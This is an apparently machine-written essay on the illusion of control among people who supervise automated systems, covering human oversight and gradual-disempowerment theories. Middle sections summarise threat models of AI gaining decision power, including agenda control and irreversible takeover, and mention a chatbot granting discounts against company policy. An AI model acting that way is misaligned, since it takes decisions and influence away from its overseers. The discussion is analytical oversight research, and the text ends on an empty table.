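# The Illusion of Control in Complex Automated Systems

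## What an illusion of control is, and how it can be measured

An illusion of control is a person's belief that their actions determine an outcome more than they do. Psychologists first studied it in games of chance. It also matters for people who supervise automated systems, since they may feel in charge of work the machine would do in much the same way without them.

The "door close" button in an American lift is an everyday example of an illusion of control. A passenger presses it, the doors close a few seconds later, and the passenger naturally concludes that the press closed them, though often it did not. To give people on crutches or in wheelchairs time to board, US rules require the doors to stay fully open for at least three seconds and not to begin closing before someone could have walked over from the call button. Pressing the button cannot shorten that time, according to the U.S.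 Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards*.

Accounts differ on what the door-close button does once the waiting time is over, even when they come from the same person, Karen Penafiel, who spoke for the lift industry's trade association. CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* relays her statement to the New York Times that working buttons had gradually disappeared since the disability law of 1990. Finney (2018), in *Does the elevator "close door" button really work?*, quotes her as denying that the button is merely a placebo and saying that it has its full function after the wait. If so, passengers can influence the doors only by pressing after the wait. The doors close either way, and passengers cannot easily tell whether their press had any effect.

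A placebo control is a button or setting that appears to work but does not perform its stated function. New York City's transport department told CNN that only about 100 of its 1,000 crosswalk buttons still worked, down from about 750 in 2004. Traffic computers had taken over the timing, and removing the buttons would have cost money. CNN also spoke to a heating engineer who, as a trainee, had to calibrate an office thermostat that was not connected to the heating. His employers had installed it to quiet a constant complainer. Some slot machines have a button for stopping the reels, although the machine fixes the result when the reels start to spin. Clark and Wohl (2021) point out in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* that many gamblers nonetheless report a compelling feeling of having caused the win.

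### The claim about automation

The claim about automated systems has three parts. As a system grows more capable, the people who supervise it

- go on feeling in control of it, or feel more in control than before;
- understand it less;
- have less influence on its results.

*Felt control* is how much a person believes they determine what a system does or what results from it. *Understanding* is how well they can explain what the system is doing and predict what it will do next. *Influence* is how much their actions actually change the result. An *operator* is anyone who runs, supervises or approves an automated system's work, such as a pilot, a control-room technician or an office worker who signs off a program's output.

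Understanding, influence and felt control can change independently. Most drivers could not explain how anti-lock brakes work, yet they decide when the car stops. An engineer watching a rocket climb may understand it thoroughly but have no means of changing its course. So evidence that operators understand a system less is not evidence that they influence it less, and neither finding shows how much control they feel they have. A full test would measure all three in the same people while varying the system's capability. If felt control fell in step with influence, operators would know they had lost control, and there would be no illusion. If felt control fell more slowly than influence, a weaker version of the claim would survive.

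*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) named the illusion and, based on experiments with card games and lotteries, defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warranted. This definition does not fit automation well, because people can expect success without feeling in control. A gambler who thinks she is lucky may expect to win without believing that she controls the dice, and an operator may expect a good result because the machine is good. For operators, an illusion of control exists when the control they feel exceeds the influence they have.

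This wording also covers people who have some influence but overestimate it. Clark and Wohl are reluctant to include them. In their view, a poker player who overestimates his skill is not under an illusion in the strict sense, because he does affect his results. But most operators are more like the poker player than a lottery ticket buyer, and a definition limited to pure chance would exclude them.

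### Measuring felt control and understanding

Researchers usually measure felt control by asking people to rate it. Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, showed people a light bulb and two buttons, and asked them after each block of trials how much control they had over the light. The scale ran from 0% (the lighting was entirely random) through 50% (the button choices had some impact) to 100% (the choices completely determined the lighting). Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, used a scale from −100 (my action totally prevents the outcome) through 0 (no control) to +100 (total control).

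The choice of scale affects how much control people appear to feel. When people have no real control, they can't underestimate it on a scale that starts at zero. Every careless or uncertain answer then counts as felt control and raises the group average above zero, even if no one has a systematic bias. On a two-sided scale, such errors can cancel out.

A yes-or-no question avoids some of these problems. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, Yon, Bunce and Press (2020) had 48 people rotate a hand out of sight while they watched a dot circle on a screen. The dot followed the hand on half the trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial on the other half, and participants knew about this even split. They claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and on 36% of the trials where they did not. Researchers can use these two figures to calculate how well people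 distinguish control from its absence and how biased they are towards claiming it. Yon and colleagues found that people could tell the difference fairly well but were still biased towards claiming control.

Researchers who run experiments of this sort often refer to the *sense of agency*, the experience of having caused an event by one's own action. It is narrower than felt control because it concerns single events. Some researchers infer it from how people judge the time between an action and its effect, without asking them about control.

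Measuring an operator's understanding requires questions with checkable answers. A researcher can pause a simulated task, hide the displays, ask the operator what the system is doing and what it will do next, and score the answers against the system's own record. Predictions are easier to score than explanations because they can be compared with what the system does next, while someone has to judge whether an explanation is good enough. Operators' ratings of their own understanding measure their confidence, which can be misplaced.

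### Measuring influence

To measure influence, a researcher compares results with and without the person's action. In its simplest form the comparison is one subtraction:

ΔP = P(good result | person acts) − P(good result | person does not act)

The upright bar means "given that", and ΔP is pronounced "delta P". A value of +1 means the good result comes every time the person acts and never otherwise. A value of zero means the action makes no difference, and a negative value means it makes the good result less likely. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* compares ΔP to a correlation coefficient, except that ΔP applies only to events that either happen or don't, and runs in one direction, from action to outcome.

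Take a light that comes on 75% of the time whether or not anyone presses a button. Over 40 trials, a person who presses on half of them should see roughly this:

| | Light comes on | Light stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Person presses | 15 | 5 |
| Person does not press | 15 | 5 |

The light comes on in 15 of the 20 trials with a press and 15 of the 20 without one, so ΔP = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The person may feel strongly responsible for the 15 successes in the top row, but the calculation doesn't include that feeling. Since their influence is zero, any feeling of responsibility exceeds it.

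People tend not to collect the data in the bottom row. Somebody who presses every time, like the impatient lift passenger, never learns what the light would do without a press, and so cannot work out ΔP from their own experience. Clark and Wohl report that frequent responding and frequent good outcomes both contribute to the false impression of a connection.

Many people do not form this impression, however. Msetfi and colleagues used the frequencies in the table, but replaced the light with a ping and the button with the space bar. Half of their 127 Irish participants rated their control at about 3 or lower on the scale from −100 to +100. The upper half averaged 43, and the lower half averaged −13, as though pressing had prevented the ping. An average for the whole group would hide this difference. In a second sample of 324 people in Britain, the median was 13.5.

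When ΔP is exactly zero, any firm claim of control is an overestimate. Overestimates are harder to identify when people have partial influence, because a rating of 50 cannot be compared directly with a ΔP of 0.5, and people disagree about what "medium control" means. It is safer to test whether ratings fall when ΔP falls.

The same subtraction applies to supervision, with "acts" now meaning that an operator is present and free to step in. Suppose a system handles 980 of 1,000 cases correctly on its own and 985 with an operator. Across all cases, ΔP = 0.985 − 0.980 = 0.005. If the operator spoiled none of the good cases, they rescued 5 of the 20 faulty ones, so ΔP for those 20 is 0.25. Both figures correctly measure the operator's effect, but over different sets of cases.

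If engineers now improve the system until it handles 998 cases correctly on its own, even a perfect operator cannot raise the overall result by more than 0.002. Part of the fall in operators' influence is therefore welcome, because it comes from having fewer faults to correct. It would be more worrying if operators also caught a smaller share of the remaining faults. In either case, they should feel less in control, at least of the overall results.

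Records from real workplaces are poorly suited to this calculation. Operators step in when something looks wrong, so results after an intervention can be worse on average than results without one, even if every intervention helped. Deciding at random who supervises what, or running the same simulated events with and without the operator, avoids this problem. According to *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, only laboratory research has shown that people perceive control where there is none, because the experimenter has to know a person's actual control and be able to adjust it, which is almost never possible in the real world.

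### Terms for supervised machines

In *supervisory work*, a person sets a machine's goals, watches it carry them out, and steps in when necessary. The person's share of the job depends on the *degree of automation*, which is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does. A gauge that highlights an unusual reading automates a little of the sensing. A system that reads the gauge, picks a response and carries it out has a high degree of automation. A machine's degree of automation is not quite the same as its capability, since a very capable machine may only give advice.

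An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Its operator might approve each step or look only at the finished work. *Human oversight* means that a person can monitor, correct or stop an automated system. A stop button that had no effect would be a placebo control, and to that extent the system would not be under human oversight.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening now, what it means, and what will probably happen next. It overlaps with understanding but concerns the present. An operator may know the manual thoroughly and still not know that the pressure has been rising for ten minutes. Operators are *out of the loop* when they have stopped following the process and are slow to notice faults or take over.

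Many machines also have *modes*, settings that change how the machine responds to the same input. A tap on a car's cruise-control switch may raise the speed in one mode and do nothing in another. A driver who is wrong about the mode will wrongly predict what the car does next, even if they understand perfectly how each mode works.

*Complacency* means checking a usually reliable system less than its faults warrant. It is reasonable to check a good system less often than a bad one, so calling an operator complacent requires some standard for how much checking would have been right. *Automation bias* means following a machine's advice over other evidence, or missing what the machine did not flag. A writer using a spelling checker can make both errors, first accepting its "correction" of a surname that was right, then overlooking "form" where "from" belonged because no red line appeared beneath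 it.

### Trusting a machine and feeling in control of it

Complacency and automation bias are often signs of too much trust, which is easy to confuse with an illusion of control. Trust is the belief that the machine will do its job, while felt control is a belief about one's own influence over it. An airline passenger who sleeps through the flight trusts the autopilot completely and knows that she has no control over it. If the autopilot is worse than she thinks, she has trusted it too much, but she is under no illusion of control. Conversely, a supervisor may distrust a system, inspect all its outputs and veto many of them, believing that his vetoes shape the results when in fact they have no effect.

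An operator's trust in the machine and her belief that she could take over can support each other. She may relax, for example, because she is sure that she could step in in time. To establish this, a researcher has to ask her about both beliefs. An operator who misses a fault may have been complacent, out of the loop or overloaded. The miss is evidence about her awareness and influence at that moment, but a researcher has to ask her whether she felt in control.

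## Why better automation could weaken understanding and influence

The classic argument that automation weakens its operators comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper on chemical plants and flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked why automating a process may add to the problems with its human operator when it was meant to eliminate those problems. She reported no experiment of her own, but argued step by step and cited other people's studies to support some of the steps.

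### What automation leaves for the operator

The problem starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and would like to do without them. They automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operator. They don't choose these remaining tasks to suit people's strengths, and may give little thought to how anyone would do them. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, call someone more experienced or take over.

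Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially fine timing, so an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again. When the output swings, he also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his correction.

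Knowledge of the process fades too. People recall best what they use often. In Bainbridge's view, they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of staff who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

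An operator also needs to understand what the process is doing now, which is much of what later researchers called situation awareness. People who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so they could develop this understanding. Someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds must decide with very little understanding of the current state.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not guarantee attention either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Good control can also hide a problem such as a slow leak, because the controller keeps the readings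 steady until it can no longer compensate.

The hardest problem is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

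Finally, operators tend to take over when something is already wrong. The situation calls for unusual actions, so they should be more skilled and less busy than average, but they are likely to be out of practice and overloaded. Bainbridge therefore suggests, as "perhaps the final irony", that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

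The "impossible task" is checking decisions in real time, so the argument has much less force where a result is easier to check than to produce, as with a completed crossword, or where the reviewer has an afternoon to check it. Bainbridge also cites contrary results. In a cockpit simulator, overall control was better with an autopilot than without one. In another study, pilots reported more planning under autopilot when the aircraft had an emergency, and the researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things. Automation may therefore improve understanding for an operator who would otherwise be overloaded.

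### The automation conundrum

Bainbridge mostly compares automated work with manual work, which doesn't by itself show that operators keep losing understanding and influence as automation improves. Endsley makes a claim of this kind in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), where she restates the *automation conundrum* she put forward in 2017 to sum up some 30 years of research. It holds that adding automation to a system, and making that automation more reliable and robust, both reduce the chance that operators will know what they need to know and be able to take over. By more automation she means that it performs more functions, runs for longer, does a larger share of the work or handles longer sequences of tasks. An AI agent that plans and carries out a two-hour job is more automated in all these respects than a program that suggests the next line of code.

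Better automation could weaken operators' understanding for two reasons that often occur together. Automating more of the work leaves operators less involved, so they know less about its current state. Higher reliability gives them less reason to check. If a machine did nearly everything but often failed, its operators would be less involved but might still watch it closely. To find out which cause matters more, researchers have to vary them separately, which is easiest to do in a simulator.

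Endsley cites a review that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. This count shows that the problem occurs, but not whether it grows as automation becomes more capable, because it leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident. Endsley also describes the *lumberjack effect*, a related idea from the psychologist Christopher Wickens that automation can improve performance in routine situations yet lead to more catastrophic results in unusual ones.

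Endsley argues that AI makes all this worse, and she lists five new ironies. She based the first, that AI was still not very intelligent, on ChatGPT and other systems from early 2023, and it is now outdated. The other four do not depend on the first. In these, she argues that people's difficulties increase as AI becomes more capable, more adaptive or more fluent. If she is right, progress since 2023 has added to the problem.

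A system that has learned from data contains no explicit rules for anyone to read, and even its developers often don't know which features of a situation it relies on. Users have to work out from experience what it can do, and they often get it wrong. Even an accurate understanding goes out of date if the system keeps learning or its makers update it. Users also can't easily tell where the system's limits lie, because the biases in its training are hidden from them and often from its developers. They tend to start from its recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it, which makes them a less independent check than they may suppose.

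People normally judge information by its source, its age and whether other sources conflict with it. A chatbot that answers everything in the same fluent, confident prose removes those cues.

The remaining irony is about how people make up for a machine's weaknesses. Operators who know they have lost track of events tend to act cautiously and gather more information, but Endsley reports that people are bad at noticing when they have lost track. Her meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between people's ratings of their own situation awareness and objective measures of it. She also cites a study in which 46% of Tesla drivers believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported greater complacency. Both answers may be accurate because, as Endsley points out, a driver using Autopilot may look around more at some moments and pay less attention at others.

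### How felt control could survive

Neither Bainbridge's argument nor Endsley's conundrum implies that operators will go on feeling in control. Misjudging one's awareness is similar to misjudging one's control, but a driver can think she sees the road well and still believe that the car is doing the driving. Bainbridge's one anecdote about operators' attitudes suggests the opposite. Managers at an automated plant had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The operators may have been bored or wanted to stay in practice, but if they had felt fully in control of the automated plant, they would have had less reason to switch to manual.

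Still, operators could continue to feel in control because of what they see. For example, a reviewer who approves or rejects each action an AI system proposes may see a good result after nearly every approval. Like the lift passenger who always presses the button, she rarely sees what would have happened without her.

When she does reject an action, she may see a fault that would otherwise have gone through. A few such catches are good evidence that she has some influence, and she may remember them well. The faults she missed may come to light weeks later in another department, if at all, and she may never hear about them.

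There is a plausible argument against these reasons to expect an illusion of control. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for weeks may conclude that she isn't needed.

### A reviewer and two systems

An invented example shows how far felt control and influence could diverge. System A makes 10 faults per 1,000 actions, and the reviewer catches half of them. Engineers replace it with System B, which makes 1 fault per 1,000. The reviewer now has less practice and less reason to look, and she catches only a fifth. Here are the results for 10,000 actions:

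| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 100 | 10 |
| Faults the reviewer catches | 50 | 2 |
| Faults she misses | 50 | 8 |
| Success rate without review | 99.0% | 99.90% |
| Success rate with review | 99.5% | 99.92% |
| Her influence (ΔP) | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Approved actions that turn out well | 99.50% | 99.92% |

Her influence over all the actions is the fault rate multiplied by the share of faults she catches. That is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for System A and 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 for System B, a 25-fold fall. A factor of 10 comes from having fewer faults to catch, and a factor of 2.5 from weaker checking. Meanwhile, her approvals turn out well more often. About one approval in 200 lets a fault through with System A, compared with about one in 1,250 with System B.

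Suppose she reviews 200 actions a day. With System A, she catches about one fault every working day and misses another. With System B, she catches about one every five weeks and misses about one every six working days. She will feel more in control of System B if she judges her control by how her approvals turn out, but less if she judges it by how often she stops something. A researcher should ask her which measure she uses, since the example leaves that open. A high approval rate in a workplace log is also ambiguous, because either a good system or a careless reviewer can produce one.

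This calculation holds only if someone fixes every fault the reviewer catches and she never rejects or spoils a good action. The second condition matters much more for the better system. If she spoiled 2 good actions in every 10,000, her influence over System A would fall only from 0.005 to 0.0048, but her influence over System B would fall to zero.

If she raised no false alarms, she could calculate her influence from her own log by dividing the faults she caught by the actions she reviewed. In practice, she often can't be sure which of her rejections were necessary, so she would have to compare reviewed actions with unreviewed ones. For System A, about 4,700 of each would give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For System B, she would need about 350,000 of each, which at 200 a day would take seven years of work with review and another seven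 without.

None of this makes System B the worse choice. Even with no reviewer, it would let through 10 faults per 10,000 actions, against 50 for System A with one. But this comparison treats all faults as equally serious. If the lumberjack effect holds and the remaining faults are the worst ones, System B could do more harm overall, but the faults its reviewer misses would have to do, on average, more than six times as much damage as those missed with System A.

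### When giving up intervention is sensible

A company that owns System B might say that the reviewer's influence doesn't matter. The company wanted its work done properly and now gets that more often, no matter who or what catches the faults. On this view, giving up intervention is ordinary delegation.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) supports this objection by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. People can have control at one level without having it at another. For example, a delivery company chooses the routes and pays bonuses for meeting delivery targets, but leaves the driving to drivers, who rely on brakes they did not design. If the parcels arrive on time, the company is in control of its deliveries.

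In the example, the company raised the success rate from 99.5% to 99.92% by choosing System B over System A. This gain of 0.42 percentage points is 21 times the gain the reviewer adds to System B. Influence has moved from the person who checks the actions to the people who choose the system, who may well be right if they feel in control.

The reviewer's position is different because System B would reach 99.90% without her. Its success is almost a foregone conclusion, and Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions from control because otherwise humanity would count as controlling the sunrise. If she believes that her approvals keep the system running well, she is under an illusion of control, even though the company has delegated sensibly. So the objection is a good answer to the charge that losing influence is always harmful, but not to the claim that people may fail to notice the loss.

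Delegation can also go wrong for the company. Chin and colleagues name four things that anyone in control needs, and the lack of any of them defeats the objection:

- The company must be able to set goals and change them later. If it can no longer alter what the system aims at, good results today give it no control over next year's.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A delivery firm that never hears about lost parcels cannot correct anything, however good its drivers are.
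- It must have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans, which Chin and colleagues call *requisite variety*. A heating system that copes with mild weather but not with a blizzard lacks it, and so does a firm whose staff can no longer do the work when the system fails.
- Those who do the work must have goals that fit the company's. Chin and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy.

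The second of these still requires understanding. A good decision-maker must have a good model of what it is trying to influence, according to a theorem that Chin and colleagues borrow from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The delivery company doesn't need to know how gearboxes work, but it does need to know how drivers will respond to its bonuses. Someone who delegates can therefore understand less about the details, provided they still understand what the system will do with the goals they give it.

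Bainbridge's point about lost practice makes it hard to tell whether an individual has delegated well. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical paper about people who follow an AI adviser, proposes this index:

disempowerment = V(alone, at the outset) − E[V(with the adviser)]

V is how much the person can achieve, judged by the goals they had at the start, and E is the average over the ways their dealings with the adviser could go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone could achieve 80 points alone and achieves 90 with the adviser. The index is −10, which means she has gained. Later the adviser gets worse and she achieves only 70, so the index rises to +10. By then she may be so out of practice that she could manage only 60 alone, so the adviser still seems to be worth 10 points to her. The loss shows only when her result is compared with her starting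 point. The paper counts always comparing with the starting point as a limitation, because unaided skill declines with disuse.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, treats deference to an AI as a problem only when it distorts how people see reality, what they value or how they act. By this standard, a reviewer who adds little has lost nothing important if she knows it and says so. But if she assures customers that her checks protect them, she has a distorted picture of her own work.

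### From operators to institutions

Companies, governments and markets also delegate to automated systems. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could collectively lose their influence this way, even without a sudden takeover by AI. Employers would replace workers and then managers, AI systems would produce a growing share of culture, and officials would leave government to software. Losses in one area would add to losses in the others. The paper argues that the loss of human influence over society's main institutions could be effectively irreversible.

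The argument assumes that institutions serve people because they need people to work, buy, vote and obey. A strike, for example, works because the factory stops when the workers leave. If the machines could run without them, the workers would lose their influence even if they kept every formal right to negotiate. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI will outperform human experts across many connected fields, and that no opposing pressure will be strong enough to stop the gradual loss of human influence. They do not measure how much control people feel they have, but an illusion of control is likely where people keep formal rights after losing the influence behind them.

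In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the RAND Corporation try to make such losses measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. They focus on *decisive coalitions*, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

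People can lose influence over a committee even when they keep most of its seats. In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human. If AI systems take two of the seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is entirely human. The three remaining people then need an AI's vote to pass anything they don't all agree on.

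This change involves two of the model's mechanisms, in which people lose places in the decision and AI systems gain them. In the third, *agenda control*, an AI system has no vote but determines which options reach the people who do. If it cuts 200 job applicants to a shortlist of three, the committee may debate at length and vote freely without knowing whom it never considered. An all-human committee could therefore feel entirely in control, and counting its seats or votes would not reveal the problem.

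In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. In an interview about the work, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse this. The AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing the systems would be costly and complicated. The second reason is Bainbridge's point about losing skills through lack of practice, applied on a larger scale.

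He also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. A falling override rate is a warning only if people are also catching a smaller share of the faults. In the reviewer example, rejections fell 25-fold, mostly because the system improved.

The model is mathematical, so it can define a loss of collective influence but can't show that one is happening. It also counts an AI system as a separate member of the group. If the system faithfully votes as some person would want, one could equally say that the person is still the member, which is the delegation objection again.

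A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, raises that objection against Kulveit and colleagues. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, people would still own the capital when wages disappeared, so they would receive the income, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Handing decisions to AI that shared human goals might even increase people's "effective control". According to the post, the scenario is convincing mainly in versions where the AI has the wrong goals or a few people end up with the power. The second outcome would still be bad for everyone else. The argument also has a gap, because an AI system can faithfully serve a company or a ministry without serving the people who depend on it.

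*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether humans were ever in control. It argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI. That seems right about individuals, whose influence could hardly fall much further. It is less persuasive about workers or voters acting together, and their collective influence is what Kulveit and colleagues expect to shrink.

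In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. The society they describe slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how others used them. His historical comparisons, which he offers as illustrations, give reason to expect resistance but don't show that it would succeed. To resist, people would also have to notice that they were losing influence. Boudreaux thinks they might not, because the loss could feel like a convenience or a relief. Neither he nor Jedlička has measured whether people would notice.

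## Psychology experiments on judging one's own control

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people notice when they have little influence, mostly with lottery tickets, buttons and lights. The researcher fixes how much influence the participants have, then measures how much they think they have. These experiments show how people misjudge their own control, a question that Bainbridge and Endsley left open. However, they do not measure understanding, and their participants do not supervise a machine.

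### Langer's lotteries

Langer thought that people confuse chance with skill. In a game of skill, it helps to choose your own moves, know the equipment, get involved and face a weak opponent. She predicted that people would become too confident if a game of chance had the same features. In her first study, participants bet on who would draw the higher card, which depends only on chance. They bet more against a nervous opponent than against a confident one.

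In Ellen Langer's best-known study, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets in the form of cards with pictures of football players. According to Clark and Wohl, 27 people picked their own card, and the experimenter gave 26 others a card matching one that somebody had picked. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had picked their card wanted $8.67 on average, over four times the $1.96 that the others wanted. Both groups asked too much, since a ticket's average winnings were about $1.

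Another study, described by Chodzyńska (2020), tested both choice and familiarity using a raffle with 26 tickets and one winner. The tickets carried either letters or unfamiliar symbols. People were more reluctant to exchange a ticket if they had chosen it or if it carried a letter. In the last of the six studies, some participants learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered to exchange their ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

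Langer concluded that these people were treating a draw as something they could influence. However, a high asking price has other possible causes. Clark and Wohl mention that people value things more once they own them and may expect to feel awful if they give up a ticket that then wins. Someone could have either reaction while knowing that every ticket had the same chance. The last study is less open to this objection because the people who learned their numbers gradually also said they were more confident of winning.

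Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of choice. Kühberger and colleagues failed to reproduce it in four experiments in 1995, according to *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog. Clark and Wohl write that a team in Quebec also struggled to reproduce Langer's effects with coin tosses and dice. But Wohl and Enzle found in *The deployment of personal luck* (2002) that people who had a choice in a game of chance felt luckier and rated their chance of winning higher.

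The effect of early success has held up somewhat better. Langer and Roth asked people to predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was right half the time. People whose successes came early overestimated how often they had been right and expected to do better in future. Eben and colleagues, in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2023), repeated the experiment online and found the effect again, but smaller than they expected. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists their second attempt as mixed.

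### Buttons, lights and depression

Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked people about control directly in *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979). On each trial, a student either pressed a button or did not, then saw whether a green light came on. At the end, the student rated how much control they had over the light. Actual control is ΔP expressed as a percentage.

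| Experiment | Actual control | What else varied | Ratings by students without depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, 50% or 75% | Nothing | About right |
| 2 | 0% | The light came on in 25% or 75% of trials | Too high when the light came on often |
| 3 | 0% | Students won or lost money | Too high when they were winning |
| 4 | 50% | Students won or lost money | Too low when they were losing |

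Students with symptoms of depression gave roughly accurate ratings of their own control in all four experiments. The idea that depressed people judge their control more accurately became known as *depressive realism*, or "sadder but wiser".

Depressive realism, the idea that depressed people judge their own control more accurately, has not held up well. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, gave a similar task to about 250 online workers and 134 students and found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to illusory control. Cobbs found in a dissertation that patients with clinical depression were no more accurate than other people. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* replied that Dev's team had repeated only the second of the 1979 experiments, which had the least robust findings, and that depressive realism occurs only under certain conditions. In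 *Accounting for depressive realism in contingency judgments*, the effect appeared only when students faced an explicit choice between "pressing" and "not pressing", which supports the point about conditions.

Researchers also dispute whether depressed people judge control accurately or simply give low ratings. Someone who always says "hardly any" will be right whenever control is zero. Dykman and colleagues (1989) found that depressed people also denied having control when they had it. But a habit of giving low ratings does not explain Alloy and Abramson's first experiment, in which the depressed students' ratings were about right even when their control was high.

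The overestimates by people without depression are also disputed. In experiments from 2005 and 2007, Msetfi and colleagues found them only when the gaps between trials were long enough, possibly because people count the gaps as evidence. In the earlier example, the light comes on in 15 of every 20 trials, with or without a press. If a participant also counts 20 empty gaps as occasions with no press and no light, the light appears to come on in only 15 of 40 cases without a press, and ΔP appears to be 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375. On this account, the participant is reasoning sensibly about a larger set of events than the experimenter had in mind.

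The important result for automation is that frequent success makes people feel more in control. Jenkins and Ward had found this in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (1965), where participants chose between two buttons. Their ratings of control rose with the number of successes but were unrelated to their actual control. Cobbs also found that people based their ratings on how often they succeeded. The results of the 1979 experiments were less extreme. The students judged partial control well and erred mainly when they had no control.

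### Overestimating low control and underestimating high control

People with no control over an outcome can only overestimate how much they have. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) argued in *Keeping the illusion of control under control* that earlier researchers had reached a one-sided conclusion because they concentrated on situations governed by chance. In three studies, they found that people with a great deal of control underestimated it. Collins (2016), in a post called *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes one task in which participants clicked a mouse and had 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% control over the result. Participants overestimated their control at the low levels and underestimated it at the high ones.

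Gino and colleagues' explanation is that people make imperfect estimates. Someone who is unsure how much control they have will tend to give an answer nearer the middle of the scale. A simple rule with invented weights shows the result:

judged control = 0.7 × actual control + 0.3 × 50%

This rule turns 0% into 15%, 15% into 25.5%, 85% into 74.5%, and 100% into 85%. It produces what looks like an illusion of control at the bottom of the scale and an illusion of powerlessness at the top, even if people have no wish to feel powerful.

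Random error may not be the full explanation. If people only made random errors, they would miss real control about as often as they imagined it. In the hand-movement experiment by Yon and colleagues, participants imagined control far more often than they missed it.

Other researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in several other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors is a project in which her collaborators report who handled the data for their joint work. On its page for this paper, *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, Moore states that Gino handled all the data files and that he never had the raw data. He also reports that a direct replication of the second study largely reproduced the original results. Cobbs's dissertation, which has no connection with Gino, also found that people overestimate their control when it is low and underestimate it when it is high. The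 pattern therefore does not depend on Gino's data alone, though the exact figures from the original studies deserve caution.

### Whether choosing creates the illusion

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reported 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. The researchers expected to confirm that people who choose between equivalent options feel more likely to succeed. In each of the first nine experiments, some participants chose a lottery number, a colour on a wheel or a chocolate, and others received one at random. The researchers used several measures, including bets with real money, and some of the lotteries had unknown odds. Choosing made no significant difference in any of these experiments. When 152 people could either choose a chocolate or leave it to chance, 69% left it to chance.

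One possible reason was that the measures were too crude to detect a difference. To check, Klusowski and colleagues made some choices matter. In the tenth experiment, one version of the lottery gave all six numbers the same chance of winning, while another gave them chances from 10% to 60%. The eleventh used pictures of chocolates with or without labels showing their flavours. The results of these and some other experiments were:

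| Task and measure | Participant chose | Participant did not choose |
|---|---|---|
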